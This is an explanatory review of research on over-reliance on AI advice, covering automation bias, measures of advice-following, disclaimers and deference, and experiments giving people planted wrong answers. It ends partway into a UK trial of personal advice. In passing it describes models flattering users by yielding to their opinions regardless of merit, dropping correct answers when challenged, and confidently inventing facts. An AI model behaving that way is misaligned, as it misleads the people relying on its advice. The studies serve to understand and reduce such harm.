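# Over-reliance on AI advice in policy and personal decisions, and how disclaimers and deference affect it

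## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI advice means following it when it is wrong or does not serve the user's aims. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem since at least the 1990s, first with cockpit alarms and later with medical software and statistical forecasts. It now affects everyday life because people bring decisions about health, money, work and family to chatbots. These run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it.

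Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to accept a better-paid job in another city when her father is ill, or a town transport official asks it whether to recommend that the council keep or cut a bus route that few people use. Both get a fluent answer within seconds and are free to ignore it. Over-reliance means following such advice more than it deserves, and it has to be distinguished from a sensible willingness to take advice. Without that distinction, we can't tell whether people in their position over-rely on the chatbot, or whether it helps if the reply warns of its own limits, agrees with what they already think, holds back, or leaves the choice to them. We also need it to judge whether a persuasive answer narrows the options they consider, so that the official never thinks of a smaller bus that runs on request.

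### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks that drew on more than 100 experts. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice although better information is at hand. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The woman with the job offer makes an error of commission if she accepts because the chatbot got the salary after tax wrong, even though the correct figure is in her offer letter. She makes an error of omission if the chatbot doesn't mention a clause in the contract that would bar her from working for a competitor, and she misses it because she never looks.

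The distinction comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the industry was automating more of the work of flying to remove human error, and the psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center suspected that the computers were creating new kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka warned these students that the aid, unlike the gauges and map, could fail.

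Out of 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. They still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68 for students without the aid.

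Over-reliance overlaps with complacency, which is slack monitoring of a system because it usually works, and some researchers would merge the two. Complacency accounts well for missed events, but less well for cases where a person sees a gauge that contradicts the system and disregards it. Skitka also denied that general slackness explained the missed events, since students without the aid caught nearly all of them on the same task. The students with the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was 94. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

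A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Telling participants that they must verify every directive had no effect, nor did adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive on the screen. Training that explained the two errors by name reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary training, but did not reduce errors of omission. This suggests that a standing disclaimer is unlikely to make people check.

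*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports similar results in medicine, where the stakes are higher. In its experiment, software alerted participants to mistakes in prescriptions. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 per cent. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants overlooked 28.7 per cent more errors than a comparison group without the software, and most of the overlooked errors were serious. A recent review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, applies the same two kinds of error, following wrong advice and overlooking what the software misses, to clinicians who consult language models.

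The bias also occurs outside busy cockpits. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Effort matters for chatbot advice too, since checking an answer usually means leaving the chat.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

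A separate line of research seems to point the other way, suggesting that people trust machines too little. Simple statistical formulas had forecast better than human experts for decades, yet people still preferred the experts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of why. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants had gone on to do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to ten dollars.

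In every study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model outperformed the humans. Yet people who had watched the model work were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform a human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake, and they named this effect algorithm aversion. It is a cause of under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice that would have improved the decision.

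In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported contrary evidence from six experiments. Lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The researchers in the field who were asked to predict one of these results expected the reverse.

The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with the participant's own judgment, and the aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm err. In their comparison groups, where nobody had seen it perform, more people chose the algorithm than the human. Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with other advisers and didn't show participants any errors. Their effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and themselves, and experienced professional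 forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate. People who ask a chatbot about a decision such as a job offer seldom get quick, repeated feedback on whether its advice was right, so the experience that produces aversion may be rare in the decisions where bad advice would do harm.

### Judge-advisor experiments and the weight of advice

Most of the evidence on how far people follow advice comes from one kind of experiment, the judge-advisor study. A participant (the "judge") gives a first answer to a question, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. The advisor has no power over the outcome. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

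weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of advice of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed everybody the same advice, 163 pounds. If a participant first guesses 143 and then changes the guess to 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. That was the average among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm. Among people who thought it came from earlier participants, the average was 0.30, equivalent to a final guess of only 149 in this example.

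Both groups relied too little on the advice. When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the best general policy is to average it with your own estimate, which is a weight of 0.5, but people usually move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way. The 163 pounds should have received more weight than 0.5 because it was the average guess of 415 people, and the person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds. If the person had weighed 143 pounds, the same 0.45 would have moved people away from the truth. The weight of advice therefore measures advice-following, which is any movement of a decision towards the advice, whether or not it is wise.

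The measure is also undefined when the advice equals the person's first answer, because the denominator is zero. This matters for chatbots that agree with their users. The person's answer has not changed, but they may well be more confident in it, so confidence has to be measured separately. Logg and colleagues did this and found that confidence rose by about nine points out of 100 after advice from an "algorithm" and by four or five after the same advice from "people".

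Over-reliance also differs from how people feel about an adviser. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-reliance is a behaviour and that trust is a state of mind that only partly governs it. A hurried person may follow advice they distrust, and people sometimes trust an adviser without following the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a charitable donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. Equal averages could conceal shifts in opposite directions, so the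 result does not prove that nobody was influenced, but it does show that influence cannot be inferred from trust ratings alone.

### Why following is not yet over-reliance

In a hypothetical test of 100 two-choice questions, an AI is right on 80 and a person working alone is right on 60. Ada follows the AI every time. She accepts all 20 of its errors but gets 80 answers right, 20 more than she would have without it. She would still get the worst possible score on a measure that counts only how often people accept wrong advice.

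Ben is more suspicious of the AI. He rejects 8 of its 20 wrong answers, but also 16 of its 80 right ones. His over-reliance rate, the share of wrong advice that he accepts, is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. His under-reliance rate, the share of right advice that he rejects, is 16 out of 80, or 20 per cent. He keeps 64 right answers from the AI and gains 8 by overruling it, for a total of 72. He over-relies less than Ada but gets fewer answers right. Carla also rejects some advice, but she chooses better what to reject and gets more answers right than either of them.

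| | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Right answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, always follows | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Ben, rejects with little discrimination | 12 | 16 | 60% | 20% | 72 |
| Carla, rejects with more discrimination | 10 | 4 | 50% | 5% | 86 |
| Dan, never sees the advice | 8 | 32 | 40% | 40% | 60 |

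When right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, overruling the AI helps only a person who is more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Carla is ten times as likely (she rejects 50 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones), but Ben is only twice as likely. Appropriate reliance therefore means rarely following wrong advice and rarely rejecting right advice. An experiment that uses only wrong advice can't show how often people reject right advice.

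Agreement with wrong advice can be mistaken for over-reliance, as Dan's row shows. He never saw the AI's answers, but his own match 8 of its 20 wrong ones. He is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and because each question has only two possible answers, he matches the AI whenever both are wrong. (This assumes that Dan finds the AI's hard questions no harder than the rest.) A study that counted agreement with wrong advice would give him an over-reliance rate of 40 per cent. Researchers avoid this by including a group without advice, or by recording a first answer and counting how often people switch to the AI's.

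In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of about 50 papers for Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu describe the same four outcomes, in which right or wrong advice is accepted or rejected. They also take up an argument by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who imagine an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time and a human who is right 60 per cent of the time. An unsure human who follows the AI has acted sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Grading by outcome counts that occasion as inappropriate reliance, while grading by strategy does not. Ada is also following her best strategy if she cannot tell good advice from bad, so her over-reliance rate of 100 per cent counts the errors she accepted but does not measure her judgment. Grading by strategy also has a limitation, because it takes the person's means of checking as given. The students in the flight simulator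 had a perfectly reliable gauge in front of them, so their strategy was poor even though the aid was right 94 per cent of the time.

All these totals count errors equally, though some errors are worse than others. If Ada's 20 errors include a dangerous dose of a medicine, 20 extra right answers about less important things may not make up for it. The totals also don't show what happens to the 60. Three months after one group of clinicians began using AI support, their ability to detect tumours without it had fallen by 6 per cent, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. This loss of skill is a different harm from over-reliance, but it makes over-reliance harder to avoid later.

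### Decisions without a right answer

The woman with the job offer cannot look up whether she ought to move. Part of her question is factual (the rent, the commute, her father's prognosis), and the two error rates apply to that part. The rest depends on what she cares about. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging the outcome instead of the advice, by asking whether the user reached their goal and ended up no worse off. On their definition, a person over-relies if they rely on the model and do not get the outcome they wanted. This is workable, but it can mistake bad luck for over-reliance. A person who takes good advice and is then laid off in a recession would count as over-reliant. Their definition of under-reliance avoids this problem because it requires that relying on the model would have brought success. The definition of over-reliance should also require that the person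 would have done better by relying less.

When there is no right answer to compare against, researchers can use several other measures. The most direct is later regret, which they can measure by asking people some months afterwards whether they would make the same choice again. But people see how only one option turned out and have to imagine the other, and many come to accept whatever they chose. Their answers also depend on when they are asked, since a move may look terrible after a month and excellent after two years.

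Fit with the person's own values comes closer to what over-reliance means here. A researcher can ask the woman, before she opens the chatbot, how much weight she gives to money, career and family, and then check her choice against her answers. But the advice may change her values as well as her choice. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the text and the writers' own opinions moved towards the opinions the model suggested. Such a change may be a distortion or an improvement, depending on how it came about, because good advice can also help people learn what matters to them. Bengio and colleagues discuss this as a question of authenticity, which means having values and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. The framework of situational disempowerment, which researchers have applied to records of real conversations,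 is based on a similar concern.

Researchers can measure later well-being with established questionnaires for mood, stress and satisfaction. But well-being has many causes besides the decision, so they can learn little from it without a comparison group whose members faced similar choices and got no AI advice. It can also mislead when a choice was right by the person's own values. If the woman stays to look after her father, she may be more tired and less happy for a year, even though she did exactly what she wanted to do. For the bus route, the relevant outcomes are those for passengers and taxpayers, not the official's well-being, and passengers and taxpayers disagree among themselves about what a good result is.

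### Disclaimers, stated uncertainty and deference

Developers can make a model's advice less commanding in several ways. A disclaimer is a general warning that the model may be wrong or is no substitute for a professional. It usually appears under the chat window and is the same for every question. Stated uncertainty applies to a particular answer. For example, a reply might include a tax calculation marked as reliable and a reading of a contract marked as doubtful.

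Disclaimers and stated uncertainty should affect the two error rates quite differently. If a disclaimer makes Ada reject one answer in ten at random, she avoids 2 of the AI's errors but also rejects 8 of its right answers. Her total of correct answers falls from 80 to 74, even though her over-reliance rate improves. A disclaimer can help only if it leads people to check the answers most likely to be wrong. Stated uncertainty could in principle show them which answers those are, provided that the doubtful wording appears more often on wrong answers.

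Deference means yielding to someone else, and it matters whether a model yields to the user's opinion, to the user's right to decide, or to a professional. If the woman mentions that she is longing to get away, a model that yields to her opinion may favour the move. Doing so regardless of the merits is sycophancy, which researchers have since tested in separate experiments. A reply that changes because the user has supplied a good reason is not sycophantic. If the model yields to her right to decide, it sets out the considerations, perhaps even a clear view, and leaves the choice to her. If it yields to a professional, it may send her to an employment lawyer about the contract. Abstention, which means declining to give any advice on a question, often comes with such a referral, but a referral can also follow a full answer.

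Advocates of a "humble" model may want it to agree with the user, leave the choice open, or refer the user to a professional, and these behaviors may have different effects. If the model agrees with the user, its advice no longer helps them catch their own mistakes. If it leaves the choice open, the user still gets the information, with less pressure toward one option. A referral to a lawyer helps a user who can afford one.

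### Why conversational models may differ from older aids

The aid in Skitka's simulator gave one instruction at a time, and each was right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the measures developed for such systems break down with language models because of how people use them. A conversation has no single moment of advice. The user asks, objects, adds a detail and asks again, so there may be no clean first answer to compare with the final one, and the model's wording can shape how the user frames the problem long before it recommends anything. The answers are also long, and a user can accept one part and reject another. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who accepts a model's argument for option A and then picks option B. The weight of advice can't be used to determine whether that user relied on the model. The same system also handles tax law, grief and spelling,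 so a user who has found it excellent at one thing may expect the same of it elsewhere.

They also point to features of the language itself. Models write in a confident, personable style whether or not the content is sound, and people tend to take fluency as a sign of accuracy. Passi and colleagues add that checking is different too. A user who doubts an answer can ask the model whether it is sure, but models sometimes respond by apologising and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, so asking again does not provide an independent check as looking at a gauge would.

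Most of this is argument, and some evidence goes against it. Passi and colleagues also cite work in which longer conversations reduced over-reliance, because they gave people more chance to find the weak points in an answer. Conversation can therefore help people check an answer as well as lead them to accept it, and only experiments can settle which effect is stronger. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring other behaviour alongside the final choice, such as whether users click on sources, what follow-up questions they ask and how confident they end up. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this approach. It pairs records of how people behaved while using a model with measurements of their over-reliance, and finds five patterns of behaviour associated with over-reliance. The long-term aim is to detect over-reliance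 during a conversation.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance won't simply fade as models improve, because a better model's errors are harder to spot. In the earlier example, if the AI is right on 99 questions out of 100, Ada makes one mistake instead of 20, which is a large gain. But overruling the AI now reduces her mistakes only if she is more than 99 times as likely to reject its wrong answer as any of its right ones. Hardly anybody is that discerning, so the sensible policy is to follow the AI every time, and the one remaining error goes unchecked. How much that matters depends on what the error is about. The calculation also requires a known right answer, and better models don't provide one for the woman's decision about her father or the official's decision about the bus.

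## Experiments in which the AI advice is wrong

The clearest way to test for over-reliance is to give people wrong AI advice on questions with known answers and compare their responses with those of a group without AI.

### Film details and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five such experiments with 3,132 people, which tested whether people with an AI at hand still admit that they don't know something. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could decline to answer any of them.

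Following an AI is usually sensible, and a person who stops thinking for themselves when its advice is mostly right may simply be saving effort. The researchers therefore needed questions that the AI would get wrong, and they chose details from films. Language models learn largely from text, and few people write down the colour of a cartoon turtle, so a model asked about it tends to invent an answer. The model in these experiments, Step 3.5 Flash from the company StepFun, was wrong almost every time. Participants never saw its name.

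In Study 1a, 314 people answered questions either alone or with the option of sending each one to the model. People without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for those with it. The tool failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with 310 new people and showed anyone who asked for advice one of three answers the model had given earlier. People declined 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent with it.

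The remaining three experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Anyone with less than an even chance of being right would therefore lose money on average by answering. In Study 3, these participants saw a reminder of this rule at every question. Study 4 kept the reminders but showed the advice whether or not people wanted it.

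| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (unasked advice), no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (unasked advice), payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

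People with AI answered more questions, got far fewer right, and were much more confident. In Study 2, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, and those with AI rated theirs at 75.9. People who decline to answer presumably give low ratings, but this explains little of the gap. Even if everyone without AI who declined had reported zero, the rest of that group would have averaged only about 36.

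Payment made people more careful. They asked for advice on fewer of the six questions (4.93 with money at stake and 5.44 without in Study 2, and 4.53 and 5.27 in Study 3) and got more answers right. But the Study 3 figures imply that paid participants with AI still lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it.

Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. In Study 4, which showed it to them unasked, "I don't know" answers almost vanished, as they had when people chose to ask. This matters because search engines and writing tools now show AI answers to people who never requested them.

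Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that payment would make people more willing to say "I don't know", and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed this weakening. In Study 3, for example, payment raised the share of "I don't know" by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In proportional terms, the increase was much larger with AI, since the share started at 2 per cent. Payment and AI did interact in their effect on accuracy in Studies 3 and 4, where payment helped only people who had the AI. But that analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction.

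Judged by outcome, the participants plainly over-relied on the AI. It is less clear that their strategy was unreasonable, because nobody told them that the questions had been chosen to make the model fail. Someone who is 30 per cent sure of a film detail and believes that chatbots are good at film trivia is sensible to take the chatbot's answer. But if participants thought the AI more reliable than their own memory, they should have consulted it more when money was at stake, and they consulted it less. They seem to have doubted the advice but not bothered to act on those doubts without payment. They may also have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

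Without payment, many people apparently copied whatever they saw. The unpaid group in Study 4 scored 7 per cent, and somebody who copied all 18 stored answers would have scored between 6 and 11 per cent. Under the answer key, the stored answer that the turtle is green is correct, and a second, which describes a white uniform with the wrong trim, is arguably correct.

### Puzzles with right and wrong advice

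Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants a mix of right and wrong AI advice, so their experiments also show what people gain when the AI is right. Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

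The survey page for each puzzle included a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, about a third of them without AI. The rest could open a chat with an AI model, and did so on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They then followed the model's answer 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The group without AI solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0 per cent of the puzzles on which the model was set to be right and 31.5 per cent of those on which it was set to be wrong. People with AI were also more confident, at 77 out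 of 100 compared with 65, although about half of the model's answers were wrong.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the model's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and the group without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The change in accuracy is a better measure. Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points when the model was wrong and rose by 25 when it was right. So even with an AI that was wrong half the time, people solved slightly more puzzles on average, about 51 per cent instead of 46. If people treated each answer the same way however often the AI erred, access to it would have raised their scores as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time.

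Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but still judges the result. The experiments recorded people's answers but not how hard they thought, so the data don't establish that scrutiny was minimal. A person who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, reached the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the model agree would count as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be reasonable when the system is better than the person. Participants who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at solving the puzzles despite that advice.

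In the second experiment, 485 people had the AI available on all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy on the puzzle without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. It had no reliable effect on how often people took wrong advice, which was 74.6 per cent without the limit and 72.3 per cent with it. Among people who used the chat at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles when the model was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong.

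The third experiment, with 450 people, offered half of them 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them at once whether each answer was right. This half rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the other half. They also accepted right advice slightly more often, at 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6. They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, and did not show the general algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

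The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, since people got both or neither. Marcoccia and colleagues used money alone and got a modest improvement, which suggests that feedback caused much of the improvement here, though the tasks were too different for a firm comparison. If so, the result gives little reason to expect a similar improvement in personal decisions, such as whether to take a job in another city, because people don't find out a minute after deciding whether the chatbot was right.

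### Doctors with flawed recommendations

The participants so far had no special knowledge of the subject and little reason to care about it, whereas doctors have expertise and a reason to care. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians. For the other half, they deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

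About 70 per cent of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Three assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to graded the reasoning. Physicians with clean recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those with flawed ones. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the flawed group. These averages cover all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered results only in the three altered cases, the gap in those cases was about twice as large.

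The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that bad recommendations are worse than good ones, but not that they are worse than none. It also shows that a medical degree and 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from errors the researchers had planted.

Planted errors may also differ from those a model makes on its own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used the actual answers of an AI system called CORA, without planting errors. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

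In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, and in 17 of these, or about 35 per cent, the physician gave up the right answer. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they judged that none did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read the sources generously. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the common advice to check an AI's sources. These physicians checked them, but this did not protect them when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

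### A short lesson about AI

Since a 20-hour course does not fully protect doctors from wrong AI advice, a few minutes of reading is unlikely to do much for schoolchildren. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. About half spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The others read only a brief introduction to what ChatGPT is and does well.

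All the pupils then saw eight mathematical puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. Four of the solutions were right and four were wrong, including one that gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams. For each puzzle, the pupils either accepted the solution or rejected it and picked an answer themselves.

Overall, pupils accepted 52.1 per cent of the wrong solutions. Those who had read the longer text accepted 48.7 per cent and the others 55.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But readers of the longer text also rejected 36.8 per cent of the right solutions, compared with 19.1 per cent in the other group, a statistically significant difference. The longer text seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling good solutions from bad. Consistent with this, pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected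 more right ones.

The study had only 36 pupils, so it could have missed a true 20-point fall in over-reliance. Its design may also exaggerate under-reliance, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options once a pupil rejected it. A pupil who rejected a right answer to work out the puzzle alone could not choose that answer after reaching it independently.

Some evidence suggests that longer teaching is more effective. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a workshop improved pupils' use of a model in a science task. According to *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, by the training organisation AI for Education, the study involved 116 middle-school pupils, 76 of whom had attended the workshop for two hours. Those 76 judged more accurately than the others whether the model's answers were correct, and 59 per cent of them asked follow-up questions,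 compared with 28 per cent of the others. The workshop included practice in questioning a model, which may matter more than being told that models make mistakes.

### Whether rarer errors make people less watchful

Most of these experiments gave people wrong advice far more often than they would get it in ordinary use. In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues asked three commercial models their film questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five of the six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did less well, and all three failed to identify Monica's car, a Toyota Aygo. Claude named a different Toyota and cited an online database of cars in films. Participants who copied every answer from GPT-5.5 or Gemini would have scored about 83 per cent, roughly three times what people scored alone.

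The three film experiments are therefore a guide to what people do with a wrong answer. The average fall in accuracy among unpaid participants, from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent, is not an estimate of how AI affects people's knowledge of films. Participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they had little chance to discover that the model was failing. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who happened to get more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. Without feedback, people seem to judge an AI by their prior expectations, which they can also bring to a model that is usually right.

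Rarer errors could still make things worse. The better the model, the less often a check turns anything up, and people tend to stop doing what never pays. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" would disappear to the same degree if the advice were usually correct. Comparing the existing studies doesn't answer the question either:

| | Share of AI answers that were wrong | How often people took the wrong answer |
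|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | about 50% | 80% of the times they consulted the AI |
| Puppart and Aru | 50% | 52% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 28% | 69% (9 of 13) |
| Chanda and colleagues | about 12% | 35% of the times they had first been right |

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) let people question ChatGPT freely and recorded the errors it made naturally. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of its 34 right answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. The table shows no sign that people accept wrong advice more often when errors are rarer, and the lowest rate comes from the study with the fewest errors. But that study's participants were specialists who had written down their own answer first, and either could explain the result. Only an experiment that randomly varied the error rate, with the same questions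 and the same kind of people, could isolate its effect. Rare errors can still do harm, as they did in Skitka's flight simulator.

The stakes in these experiments were also tiny. Since even ten cents changed behaviour a little, a person deciding about surgery or a mortgage would presumably take more care. But paid participants in the film studies still got no more than 17 per cent right with AI, because motivation could not supply facts they did not know, such as what Monica drives. High stakes help most when people can check the advice independently, and least in unfamiliar subjects, where they are most likely to ask for advice.

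### Experts who reject good advice

People who know a subject well seem to resist wrong advice better. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about teaching. When both groups saw only the AI's label and the label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and online participants 76 per cent. But the habits that protect experts in such cases can also keep them from benefiting from good advice.

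Figures in the study by Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA answered about 87.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while the physicians who used it ended with 82.6 per cent, so they would have scored higher by copying it every time. In 61 cases the physician began with a wrong answer, saw CORA's right one and still ended up wrong, compared with 17 cases in which the physician gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. Under-reliance therefore led to more wrong answers than over-reliance, though not necessarily to more harm to patients.

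An earlier trial found the same pattern more starkly. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only the usual resources. Distrust of the model could explain why access didn't help more, but so could poor questioning of it.

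Later trials were more encouraging. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a hospital's account of a randomised trial, reports that physicians with a chatbot did better on several patient-care tasks than those without one, and spent more time on each case. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but did not outperform the AI alone. It also cites Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis of diagnosis studies, in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures. The size of the benefit varied widely, and the studies carried a substantial risk of bias, including the tendency of journals to publish favourable results.

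Students can also make more errors by rejecting correct AI advice than by following wrong advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during quizzes. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, while in 13 they followed an incorrect one. The difference partly reflects how seldom ChatGPT was wrong, which gave students few chances to follow bad advice. People can therefore accept most of the wrong answers they get and still make more errors by rejecting correct ones.

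## Randomised studies of advice on money, health, work and relationships

Most decisions about a pension, a job or a marriage have no known correct answer, unlike questions about film details, puzzles or diagnoses, so researchers cannot plant a wrong answer and count who accepts it. They can still randomly assign people different advisers or different advice and compare what those people do next. This shows how much the advice influenced them, but it is harder to tell whether it left anyone worse off.

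### Personal problems in real life

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial of everyday advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The 2,302 participants, broadly representative of UK adults, each chose health, careers or relationships, answered 16 questions about their own situation, and then talked with the model for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of them returned to report whether they had followed its advice.

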